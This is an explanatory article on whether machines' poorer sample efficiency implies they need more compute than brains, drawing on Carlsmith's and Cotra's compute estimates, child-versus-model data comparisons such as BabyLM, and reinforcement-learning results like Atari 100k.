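# Sample inefficiency of machine learning as a reason machines may need more compute than brains

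## Why might worse learning mean that machines need more compute than brains?

A learner is more sample-efficient, or data-efficient, the less data or experience it needs to reach a given level of performance. People are generally far more sample-efficient than the machine-learning systems that match them. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing about five million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play roughly 180,000. The comparison isn't exact, because AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player, but no professional has played anywhere near five million games.

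Some people reason that if machines learn so much worse than people, a machine will have to perform more operations than a brain to do the same things. This would affect earlier forecasts by the technology forecasters Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who tried to predict when humanlike machines would arrive by estimating when computers would match the brain's computing power. If machines need more computing power than brains, the predicted dates would move later, perhaps by a little and perhaps by decades, depending on how much more they need.

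### Data, parameters and operations

Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. People often compare parameters loosely to synapses, the connections between neurons. Training a network means running it on data and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. A language model's training data is text, split into tokens that are on average somewhat shorter than words.

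The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in something like scientific notation. FLOP measure the total computation in a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a chip's speed.

That total is the training compute. Running compute, which the trained system uses each time someone runs it, is usually tiny by comparison. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

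Compute efficiency is how few operations a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, however much data it uses. Improving sample efficiency can reduce compute efficiency, because some ways of learning more from each example require more operations per example. The neuroscientist Blake Richards described this trade-off in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019*. Ordinary gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, uses the slope of the error to adjust the parameters, and the compute it needs per step grows in proportion to the size of the network. Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error. They are arguably much better, but people avoid them because their compute per step grows much faster with network size. Weight perturbation makes random changes to the parameters and keeps the ones that bring reward.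 Each step takes little compute, but the method takes longer to work as the network grows.

### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when AI systems might match people. After consulting more than thirty experts, he thought it more likely than not that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could match the brain at any cognitive task, if someone had already written or trained the right software. He considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and put the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%.

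The main estimate is based on counting signals across synapses. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing a signal about 0.1 to 1 times per second, and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low ends gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ends gives 10^17 FLOP/s. He calls such figures back-of-the-envelope calculations and reports no consensus among neuroscientists.

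The rate has to cover learning as well as skilled performance. In a note to Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his summary of the report, Carlsmith counts learning a new task as one of the tasks the brain performs, so a system that only reproduced an adult's existing skills would not qualify. The experts differed on how much compute learning adds. Richards would allow about one FLOP per signal for the signals alone, and ten times as much for learning. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, Pearlmutter guessed that making a system adaptive only doubles its compute, which is roughly the increase in large artificial networks that engineers have already optimised. Either figure fits within Carlsmith's range.

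To compare a brain with a training run one needs a total, and that means choosing a length of time. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took a billion seconds, about 32 years, as the time an intelligent person needs to get from infancy to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

This is lifetime compute. Uncertainty about the rate affects the 10^24 estimate much more than the choice of 32 years does. Stopping at 16 years would only halve the total, while Carlsmith's plausible range of rates gives totals from 10^22 to 10^26.

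A deeper disagreement is over whether a lifetime is the right thing to count. The argument from sample inefficiency assumes that it is, because it compares a machine's training data with one person's experience. But one could also count evolution as part of the brain's training. Cotra roughly estimates that all animal nervous systems since the first neurons have performed 10^41 FLOP, which makes any machine's compute look small. A commenter on the forum post *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argues against counting evolution this way. In the commenter's analogy, the genome corresponds to the code of a learning program, and the learning a person does after birth corresponds to training.

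### Two versions of the argument

The simpler version concerns training:

1. To reach a given level of performance, a machine needs more data or experience than a person does.
2. A learner has to perform operations on every piece of data it learns from.
3. So training a machine to match a person takes more operations than a brain performs while growing up, which is to say more than about 10^24 FLOP.

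The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone, because training compute is the amount of data multiplied by the operations spent on each piece, and the premises cover only the amount of data. A machine that needs a thousand times as much data as a person, but spends a thousandth as many operations on each piece, uses the same amount of compute. In Cotra's figures, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of play but used only about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of one lifetime's compute. That is about 10^10 FLOP per second of experience, compared with the brain's 10^15. AlphaStar learned only one game, so it does not refute the argument. But the argument needs the further premise that a machine able to match a person across the full range of tasks would spend roughly as many operations on each piece of data as a brain does.

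There is some reason to believe that premise, because each parameter in a plain neural network takes part in about one multiplication and one addition every time the network runs. A network with as many parameters as a brain has synapses would therefore take a lot of compute to run on any hardware. Cotra built her main estimates this way, and they show the result of the argument in its strongest form. She supposed a machine running at about 10^16 FLOP/s and estimated how much data it would need by extrapolating from the networks of 2020, in which bigger models needed more data. Her lowest estimate of this kind had a median of about 10^31 FLOP. Dividing that by the running rate gives 10^15 seconds of experience, or about a million lifetimes.

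The other version of the argument concerns the finished system:

1. Training is a search for parameter settings that do the task.
2. A worse learner tends to settle on a worse solution.
3. A system with a worse solution has to make up for it by being larger, or by searching longer for each answer.
4. So the trained machine needs more operations per second than a brain.

Addition is a toy example of how worse learning can require a bigger learner. A learner that discovers how to carry digits can add any two numbers using one short rule and a hundred memorised sums of single digits. Without that rule, a learner would have to store a million separate answers just to add numbers below a thousand, so it would need to be vastly bigger to pass the same test. Similarly, a language model that writes out many attempts at a problem and checks each one might be using extra compute at run time to make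 up for something that a better learner would have known.

Cotra's 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, is a mild form of this view. It was a judgement based on how sophisticated the network designs of 2020 seemed. She drew some support from a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, in which human technologies tended to use ten to a thousand times as much energy in operation as their natural counterparts. The two versions of the argument also compound, because a larger system uses more operations on each piece of data and, if the 2020 pattern holds, needs more data too. In Cotra's model, a tenfold increase in running compute therefore means roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute.

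Still, slow learning is weaker evidence of a bad final solution than it looks, because a learner can need an enormous amount of practice and end up with an excellent method, as AlphaGo Zero did. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a researcher at DeepMind, raised a possibility that would directly undermine the second version. The brain might need so many neurons because learning on the job is hard, and a much smaller computation might reproduce what the brain does once the learning is over. If so, a machine that did its learning beforehand, however wastefully, could run on less compute than a brain.

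### What Carlsmith and his experts made of learning

Carlsmith warns that hardware sufficient to run a system is not sufficient to train it, and that the training data may be unavailable even when the computing power is available. His estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s therefore does not measure how hard it would be to produce the software. He distinguishes this estimate from the FLOP/s needed if we count only systems that a realistic training process could find. The second version of the argument is a claim about this latter quantity, which Carlsmith leaves aside because it depends on further questions about which systems people could find and how.

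His summary does not list poor machine learning among the reasons the brain's figure might exceed 10^17 FLOP/s. The reasons it lists concern biology: finer timing between neurons, more computation inside each cell, learning processes at the synapse that need more compute, or more synapses and faster firing than he assumed. Richards, Marblestone and Christiano do not give it as a reason in their interviews either. Richards does remark that people learn many tasks that evolution never prepared them for, from comparatively little data, but he uses this to infer what kind of learning rule the brain has. He infers that the rule probably needs about as much compute as ordinary gradient descent, since weight perturbation would need more data than people get.

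Christiano comes closest to giving a reason to expect machines to need at least as much compute as brains. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he argues that brains can do so many things that there is probably at least one task which uses a large part of the brain's resources and on which its method is within a factor of ten or a hundred of the most efficient possible. No machine could be vastly more efficient than the brain on such a task. But this limit would apply however well the machine learned, so it doesn't show that worse learning raises the compute a machine needs.

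### Lifetime compute as a forecasting anchor

Cotra used sample inefficiency in a forecast. She estimated how much compute it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train "transformative" AI, meaning roughly AI able to multiply the rate of economic growth. She considered six hypotheses, each anchored to a biological quantity, and gave each a probability. The short, medium and long horizons in the table refer to how much experience makes up one useful piece of training data.

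| Hypothesis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime compute of one brain | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon (hours to decades) | 10^38 | 15% |
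| All computation over evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She left the remaining 10% for the chance that even the evolutionary total would fall short.

The median in the lifetime row is 10,000 times lifetime compute, because Cotra did not think lifetime compute itself was a credible estimate, even assuming a lifetime was the right anchor. She first raised it about a thousandfold, for three reasons. Existing models were already trained on far more than a lifetime of data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had taken in about a hundred lifetimes' worth of continuous reading. Babies may also start with built-in expectations about faces, objects and language that a machine would have to learn. And training seemed to her more like manufacturing something than operating it, and in Christiano's comparison human technology did worst at manufacturing, by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. She then raised the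 estimate another tenfold to rule out amounts of compute so cheap that somebody would surely have tried them.

Even after these adjustments she gave the hypothesis only 5%. For it to be true, either a system much smaller than a brain would have to be enough, which would make human designs far more efficient than those of natural selection, or researchers would have to beat existing trends in sample efficiency by a huge margin within two to five years, and she knew of no plausible path to that. She also expected that if a transformative system could be trained for a few hundred or a thousand times the roughly one million dollars spent on AlphaStar, some company would already have spent the money.

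The market argument depends on what companies had tried by 2020, and the 5% applies only to that year's algorithms. Cotra expected better algorithms to later lower the requirement, possibly to below 10^23 FLOP, but she seems to have underestimated how quickly they would improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes her overly late forecast, centred on the 2050s, mainly to her low estimate of algorithmic progress and much less to her choice of anchors.

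So the argument that machines will need more compute than brains because they learn worse depends on three claims: that machines really do need more data than people, that needing more data means needing more operations, and that the gap in data will last.

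## How much language and sensory experience do people and models learn from?

Language is the easiest place to check whether machines need more data than people, because one can count words for both. Nobody has recorded everything a child hears, so the human figures are extrapolated from samples of family life. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) puts a soft upper limit at about a million words a month, and a figure nearer 100,000 for children who hear little speech. By age five, that adds up to between 6 million and 60 million words. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, use a similar range for early development, 10 million to 100 million words.

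By age 20 a person has heard roughly 30 million to 200 million words. Reading adds to this. Someone who gets through two or three books a week takes in about 10 million more words a year, so Frank's upper figure for a literate 20-year-old is 400 million. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, starts instead from a rate of about 2,000 words an hour, heard or read. With 16 waking hours a day, that gives

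2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 2 × 10^8 words by adulthood.

Developers of open models often publish the size of their training sets. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong lists several: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. At about three quarters of a word per token, these models were trained on between 11 trillion and 30 trillion words.

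| Age | Words a person has taken in | Model's words divided by person's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 million to 60 million | 200,000 to 5 million |
| 20 | 30 million to 400 million | 30,000 to 1 million |

With Patel's estimate of 200 million words, the ratio would be between about 50,000 and 150,000. He puts the difference at close to a millionfold because he thinks the largest training sets may contain hundreds of trillions of tokens.

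These ratios measure how much text developers chose to use, which may be far more than a model needs to match a person. In 2023 Frank found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude, using GPT-3 (5 × 10^11 tokens) and DeepMind's Chinchilla (10^12). The gap has grown more than tenfold since then because companies had more text and could afford to train on it, not because models have become worse learners. Much of that text covers things that no single person knows, such as the case law of many countries or the documentation of thousands of programming libraries. A fairer test is to give a model only as many words as a child gets.

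### Models trained on a child's share of words

The best-known test of this kind is the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 10 million words or at most 100 million, roughly what a 12-year-old has heard. The 2026 round kept the 100-million-word limit and added a multilingual track. Entrants may show a model the same text more than once. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers capped total exposure in that round at ten times the word limit.

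The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%. For the human baseline, 20 paid participants each judged 335 pairs. Individuals scored about 90%, and their pooled answers scored 96%.

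Two further studies used speech from real homes. *Baby Scale*, by Feng and colleagues, used transcripts of video recorded from children's point of view in 20 English-speaking families with children aged 6 to 36 months. It trained one model per family, others on mixtures of families, and others on all 20. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, by Feng and Frank (October 2026), used a later release of the same recordings, with 4.67 million words. Both studies tested their models on Zorro, a grammar test like BLiMP with a smaller vocabulary, and compared the results with chance rather than with a human score.

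The table combines their results with those collected by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (September 2026). PoSH-Bench, which appears in one row, tests constructions that children rarely hear. GPT-2 learns to predict the next word, and GPT-BERT also learns to fill in missing words.

| Model | Training data | Test | Score |
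|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | BLiMP | 86% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million words | BLiMP | 81% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million words | BLiMP | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 10 million words | PoSH-Bench | 65% |
| GPT-2 | 2.8 million tokens, 20 families | Zorro | 67% |
| GPT-2 | 142,000 tokens, average of single families | Zorro | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 25,000 words of home speech | Zorro | 59% |

The best score, 86%, is not far below an individual person's 90%, but the model got a billion words of exposure from ten passes over 100 million words. Children process syntax much as adults do by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words once. The organisers of the early rounds defended repetition by saying that people go back over their memories. GPT-2, which is closer to the large language models in common use, does much worse than GPT-BERT. Bazin and colleagues found that models hardly beat guessing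 on questions such as turning "the boy is happy" into "is the boy happy?", at any size of training set up to 100 million words.

However, BLiMP may be a poor test for detecting differences in the amount of training data. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the entries trained on 100 million words did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on vastly more text. Models trained on child-sized amounts of text fall short more clearly on other tests. They score below people on GLUE, which tests language understanding, and within a few points of chance on EWoK, which tests everyday knowledge about objects, places and people.

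More data of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Going from 10 million to 100 million words raised GPT-BERT's score by only five points, and Bazin and colleagues found that the extra words mostly didn't help where models were already weak. The kind of text doesn't seem to explain the shortfall either. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues infer that children and language models learn differently, since a good model of a child should be sensitive to what children hear.

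The family recordings are weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because all 20 families together supply only about as much speech as one child hears in three months to a little over two years. They do show what models learn first. In *Baby Scale*, grammar scores rose with the amount of data, while EWoK scores stayed at 50%. Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of dialogue that GPT-4 had written to resemble conversations with children. Scores on every test then rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Feng and colleagues suspect that the synthetic conversations cover more of the world than talk at home does.

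In October, Feng and Frank studied how much a model learns about language in general and how much about one household. They trained 144 models, each on 100,000 words from one of 16 children's homes. Every child's models predicted speech from that child's home better than speech from the others, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. Words missing from the model's training text, which could include names and household terms, made up only 6% of the words tested but accounted for about 95% of this advantage. A program that only counts five-word sequences reproduced most of the pattern across homes. Mixing speech from up to 18 children, with the total held at 100,000 words, improved prediction across homes but did not clearly improve grammar. Children, by contrast, learn to understand strangers from an equally narrow sample.

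Some of the shortfall may come from the training methods. Feng and Frank found that stronger safeguards against memorising and longer training usually worked better than their standard settings. These scores therefore reflect present methods, and better ones might learn more from the amount of language a child gets.

### Children's word learning speeds up

People and models also differ in how they learn over time, which comparing totals hides. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used repeated checklists on which parents had marked the words their children could say. The checklists covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese.

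Frank started from a simple picture in which each word is a bucket and each time the child hears it adds a drop. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. He then let the drops change size with age. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to

(age)^κ,

with other factors for how hard the word is and how efficiently that child learns. If κ is 1, the drops stay the same size, and a child who doubles in age, and so has heard about twice as much, has twice the odds of saying the word. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five sets of data. At those values, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by something like 1,500 to 10,000.

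For comparison, he trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. He fitted a similar curve to the model's progress in predicting each word, and κ was near 1. It was also near 1 when he trained separate models on increasingly large samples, starting from half a million words. Each further increase in data therefore removed about the same proportion of a model's remaining error, while for children the proportion grew.

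The formula uses age, though, and more than the amount of language changes between a child's first and third birthdays. Children's memory improves, and they process speech faster. They also get better at pronouncing words they may already understand, which matters because the checklists recorded what they said. The exponent therefore combines all these changes and does not isolate the improvement in learning from experience. Frank's evidence also comes from a statistical fit rather than an experiment that could show the cause.

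Still, if the acceleration is even partly due to learning, no single ratio describes the gap between people and models. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it. A few years later, the same child can hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Children learn words fairly slowly at first and then speed up, partly by using the language they already know to work out the rest, but the small models in Frank's study did not speed up.

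### Counting what children see

Word counts leave out the rest of a child's experience. A child who learns the word "dog" has usually seen, heard and touched dogs, while a model trained on text learns about dogs only from text. If sensory experience counts as training data, people may not be learning from less data than models do.

Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, made this case with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and LeCun supposed that each carries 10 bytes per second:

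16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 bytes.

LeCun put a language model's training data at 10^13 tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. On these figures, the child has received about 50 times as much data and passes the model's total after 300 waking hours. He was arguing that machines should learn how the world works from video and other sensory input, since text alone holds too little information. More recently, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he has compared the child with all the text on the internet, which he puts at about 10^14 bytes. That would reduce the ratio to about 11.

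The LessWrong post corrects several of LeCun's numbers. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that an optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits per second, an eighth of what LeCun assumed. The two eyes see mostly the same things, so the post's author counts the second eye as adding only 20% to the first. Over the 2 × 10^8 seconds that a child is awake before age 12, this gives

1 million fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 2 × 10^8 seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits.

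The estimate for text also needs correcting. Training sets have grown to 4 × 10^13 tokens, but text is predictable, so a token that takes 16 bits to store carries only about 4 bits of information. A large 2026 text corpus therefore holds about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, and the 12-year-old's visual input is 15 times as large. (The ratio is 4 if the text is counted at its full storage size.) Using the 4-bit figure, a four-year-old has received about four times as much information as the corpus holds, compared with LeCun's estimate of 50 times.

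Even 15 probably overstates how much a child can learn from seeing, because a child spends hours looking at the same rooms and faces, and the estimate counts each second as new. The guinea pig measurements account for the retina's compression of the image, but not for this repetition. The text estimate already excludes most of what a good reader could guess from the surrounding words. It is unknown how much smaller the visual figure would be if it also excluded what was predictable. Byrnes adds that the comparison omits the images current models train on, which would raise the machine's total.

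Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory experience between birth and adulthood, which would leave the model with tens to thousands of times more data. If a 12-year-old's 2.4 × 10^15 bits of vision made up 100 billion tokens, each token would represent 24,000 bits, compared with 4 for a token of text. So a person's visual input can be larger than a text corpus when measured in bits but far smaller when measured in tokens.

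### What machines have got from seeing

Pictures have so far done little to help models that learn from few words, but this is only slight evidence against the idea that sensory experience explains children's efficiency with words. The third BabyLM round, in 2025, included a track in which half of the 100 million words supplied came with images. Its only entry did worse than the organisers' own models, which scored below the best text-only models on language tests. The organisers, Charpentier and colleagues, think the image data they supplied may have held entrants back, and a paper at the accompanying workshop did report better results than their models. Captioned pictures are also a poor substitute for moving around in the world.

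In a 2022 workshop paper, *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Emin Orhan estimated that self-supervised algorithms would typically need between a million and a billion years of natural video to recognise objects as well as people do. These algorithms learn from images without human labels. Orhan extrapolated the estimate from a scaling experiment that tested object recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show.

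Orhan warned that the exact figures depend on the assumptions, but even the most optimistic were orders of magnitude longer than a human lifetime. Matching people on versions of ImageNet that test robustness would take longer still. But the estimate extrapolates a long way from the algorithms of 2022, so it is weak evidence about how much experience a current vision model would need.

### People who cannot see or hear

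Blind and deaf people offer a test of whether intelligence depends on the volume of sensory data. Byrnes estimates from memory that more than 99% of the data entering the brain is visual, and more than 99.5% is visual or auditory. Yet people blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that require sight. A sighted 12-year-old has received 15 times as much information as a large text corpus contains. If Byrnes's proportions are right, a blind 12-year-old has received less than a hundredth of that, or at most about 15% of the corpus.

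The same reasoning applies to language. Patel points out that deaf people who use sign language and reading develop full general intelligence from far fewer than 200 million words. Byrnes extends his argument to deafblind people, who by his figures miss more than 99.5% of the usual input. Neither Byrnes nor Patel cites studies. The claim about blindness hardly needs any, but the deafblind case is less clear because deafblindness from birth is rare and often comes with other disabilities. Helen Keller, the most famous example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

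The argument also depends on how much information the other senses provide. One guess, in the LessWrong post, is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own body might together double the visual total. If so, a blind child would still receive about half of the usual information, and the test would show much less. Byrnes says the right way to calculate these shares is controversial.

Even if Byrnes's figures are right, the argument does not show that sensory experience is useless. A blind child can still learn by handling a cup and dropping it. A small amount of such experience may teach most of what a child needs to know about objects, which would make a sighted child's extra data largely redundant. That would fit what we know about visual data, and would mean nobody should add a petabyte of vision to the human side of the comparison. Innate knowledge could also make up for missing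 input.

### How large a gap remains

Counting words alone, today's text models learn from 30,000 to a million times as many as a 20-year-old has, though they probably need less than that to do what people do. Comparing when children and models can pick up a new task from instructions or examples gives a lower figure. Frank notes that even a child who has heard little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM entries with prompts of this kind but concluded that the models had seen too little text to respond reliably. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for learning from a prompt first appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 30 to 600 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

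Counting sensory experience in tokens, as Patel does, also leaves models using tens to thousands of times as much data as people. Counting it in bits makes the gap disappear, but this requires treating every second of vision as useful training data. The redundancy of vision and the abilities of blind people make that hard to believe. A reasonable estimate is therefore that models need about a hundred to a million times as much data as a person to become generally competent in language.

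## How much practice do people and reinforcement learners need?

A language model learns from text that people have already written. A system that learns to play a game or drive a car usually has to try things and see what happens, so one can measure its practice in hours and compare it with a person's. The comparison varies greatly from task to task and depends on whether practice inside the system's own simulation counts.

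### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in some environment and receives a number, the reward, which it learns to make as large as possible over time. In an Atari video game the actions are joystick moves and button presses, and the reward is the change in the score. The agent needs a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives a high return. The return is the sum of future rewards,

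r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

When a language model trains on text, the next token shows it the right answer every time. An agent never sees the right action. It sees only the reward, and has to work out which actions were good. One common method is to learn a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, which estimates the return from taking that action and playing well afterwards. After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards

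r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′. Knowledge of a reward therefore spreads backwards gradually. The action just before the reward gains value first, then the action before that, and so on over many updates.

This takes a lot of experience when rewards are rare. Suppose a player must make ten correct moves in a row, each from four options, before scoring anything. An agent that starts by acting at random will manage this about once in a million attempts (4^10), and until then it has no reward to learn from. When a reward does arrive, the agent still has to find out which of its earlier actions mattered. In StarCraft, AlphaStar got its main reward only at the end of a game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). A game lasts about ten minutes and AlphaStar acted roughly every 0.37 seconds,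 so it made about 1,600 decisions per reward.

### From 38 days to 13,300 years

DQN (Deep Q-Network), which DeepMind published in 2015, learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score. It played each game for 200 million frames, which at 60 frames per second is about 930 hours, or 38 days of continuous play. DeepMind compared its scores with those of a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, so DQN had more than 400 times as much practice. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that DQN was still slightly behind the tester on the median game among the 26 that later became the standard test of efficient learning.

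AlphaStar needed far more. One can estimate how much from the training set-up that DeepMind described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, as the LessWrong post does. DeepMind ran 12 learners side by side for 44 days. Each processed about 50,000 steps per second but used every step twice, so only about 25,000 of those steps were new. A step covered 0.369 seconds of the game on average. That gives

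12 × 25,000 steps per second × 0.369 seconds × 44 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 4.2 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 13,300 years of play. This is the total for all 12 learners, some of which were there only to find weaknesses in the others. Each one got about 1,100 years. Before any of this, AlphaStar had imitated 971,000 recorded games between people, about 18 years of play, which was enough to put it in the top 16% of players. Playing against itself took it above 99.8% of them. A person can become competitive at StarCraft in well under a year of play. Reaching AlphaStar's final level surely takes people longer, but nobody has had a thousand years.

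The total of 4.2 × 10^11 seconds is also much lower than Cotra's rough figure of 10,000 lifetimes. It equals about 420 lifetimes of a billion seconds each. AlphaStar would then have used about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per second of experience rather than 10^10, which is still thousands of times less than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain.

### How a learned model saves real experience

DQN and AlphaStar are model-free, meaning that they learn which actions pay off without learning to simulate the game. A model-based agent also learns a model of its environment, often called a world model, and uses it to get more out of each hour of real play. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe an agent that does this in four steps:

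1. It learns the model. One network turns the screen into a compact list of numbers describing the situation. A second network takes that list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and the reward.
2. It plans. Before acting, it samples several actions, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and spends more of its search on the ones that look best.
3. It learns from the plan. The search usually finds a better action than the agent would have picked on its own, so the agent trains its policy to choose that action immediately next time.
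4. It goes back over old play. A recording from early in training shows what happened after a beginner's moves, which says little about how well the agent would do from the same position now. The agent therefore searches again from the old position with its current model and policy, and learns from the new estimate.

The fourth step gives bad estimates when the model is bad, so early in training, and for recent recordings, EfficientZero V2 relies on the rewards it actually received.

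The Dreamer agents, by the DeepMind researcher Danijar Hafner and colleagues, use their model to practice instead of using it to plan each move. Starting from a moment of real play, the agent acts for a short stretch inside the model and learns from the rewards the model predicts. The stretches have to be short because small errors in the predictions build up. Wang and colleagues suspect that even the 15 steps in DreamerV3, the 2023 version, may be too many.

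A world model also helps when rewards are rare, because the agent can learn to predict the next frame even when the score stays the same. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) switched off different sources of learning in the DreamerV3 agent in turn, and found that it depended mostly on learning to predict and reconstruct what it saw, and less on the rewards.

Model-free agents can reuse old experience too. DQN updated its network once for every four steps of play. BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster), a model-free agent from 2023, does best with eight updates for every step, which is 32 times DQN's rate.

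In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), an agent called EMERALD needed 17 hours of computation on one graphics card to learn from less than two hours of play in the game Breakout. DIAMOND, another agent with a world model, needed 75 hours.

### The two-hour Atari test

Researchers usually measure these savings with a test called Atari 100k. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, and each action lasts four frames, so it plays each game for 1.85 hours. That is close to the two hours that DeepMind's tester had. Researchers then convert the agent's score to a human-normalised one:

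(agent's score − score of random play) / (human's score − score of random play).

A score of 0 is no better than pressing buttons at random, and a score of 1 matches the tester. EfficientZero V2 has a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 across the 26 games. Wang and colleagues call this superhuman performance, but the agent beat the tester on only 15 of them.

| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 | Human-normalised |
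|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,558 | 0.19 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The mean hides this because a very good result on one game can add 13 points to the total, while a complete failure can lower it by only one. Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing supply about two thirds of EfficientZero V2's total. These games reward quick reactions and give points often. An agent that can change its move every fifteenth of a second and never gets tired may beat a person at them without being a better learner. The median is more informative, but it would stay the same if the score on every game below it fell to zero.

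On nine of the games, the tester beat every machine that Wang and colleagues compared. Most of the nine either give points only after a long series of actions, as Private Eye and Seaquest do, or make the player explore a maze, as Alien and Ms. Pac-Man do. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only for reaching the other side. EfficientZero V2 never scored a point, while BBF averaged 25.5. The test is easier for machines than Atari as a whole, because its designers chose games that don't need advanced exploration or memory. For example, it leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, which is famous for rarely giving points.

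Two results from 2026 show that the scores have changed little. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) presents a model-free method that trains several networks together and resets layers in which a few parameters have grown too large. The table compares this method with earlier agents that also had 1.85 hours of play.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | Games above human |
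|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.90 | 1.16 | 14 of 26 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 of 26 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 of 26 |
| Stabilised Q-learning | 2026 | 1.80 | 1.05 | 14 of 26 |

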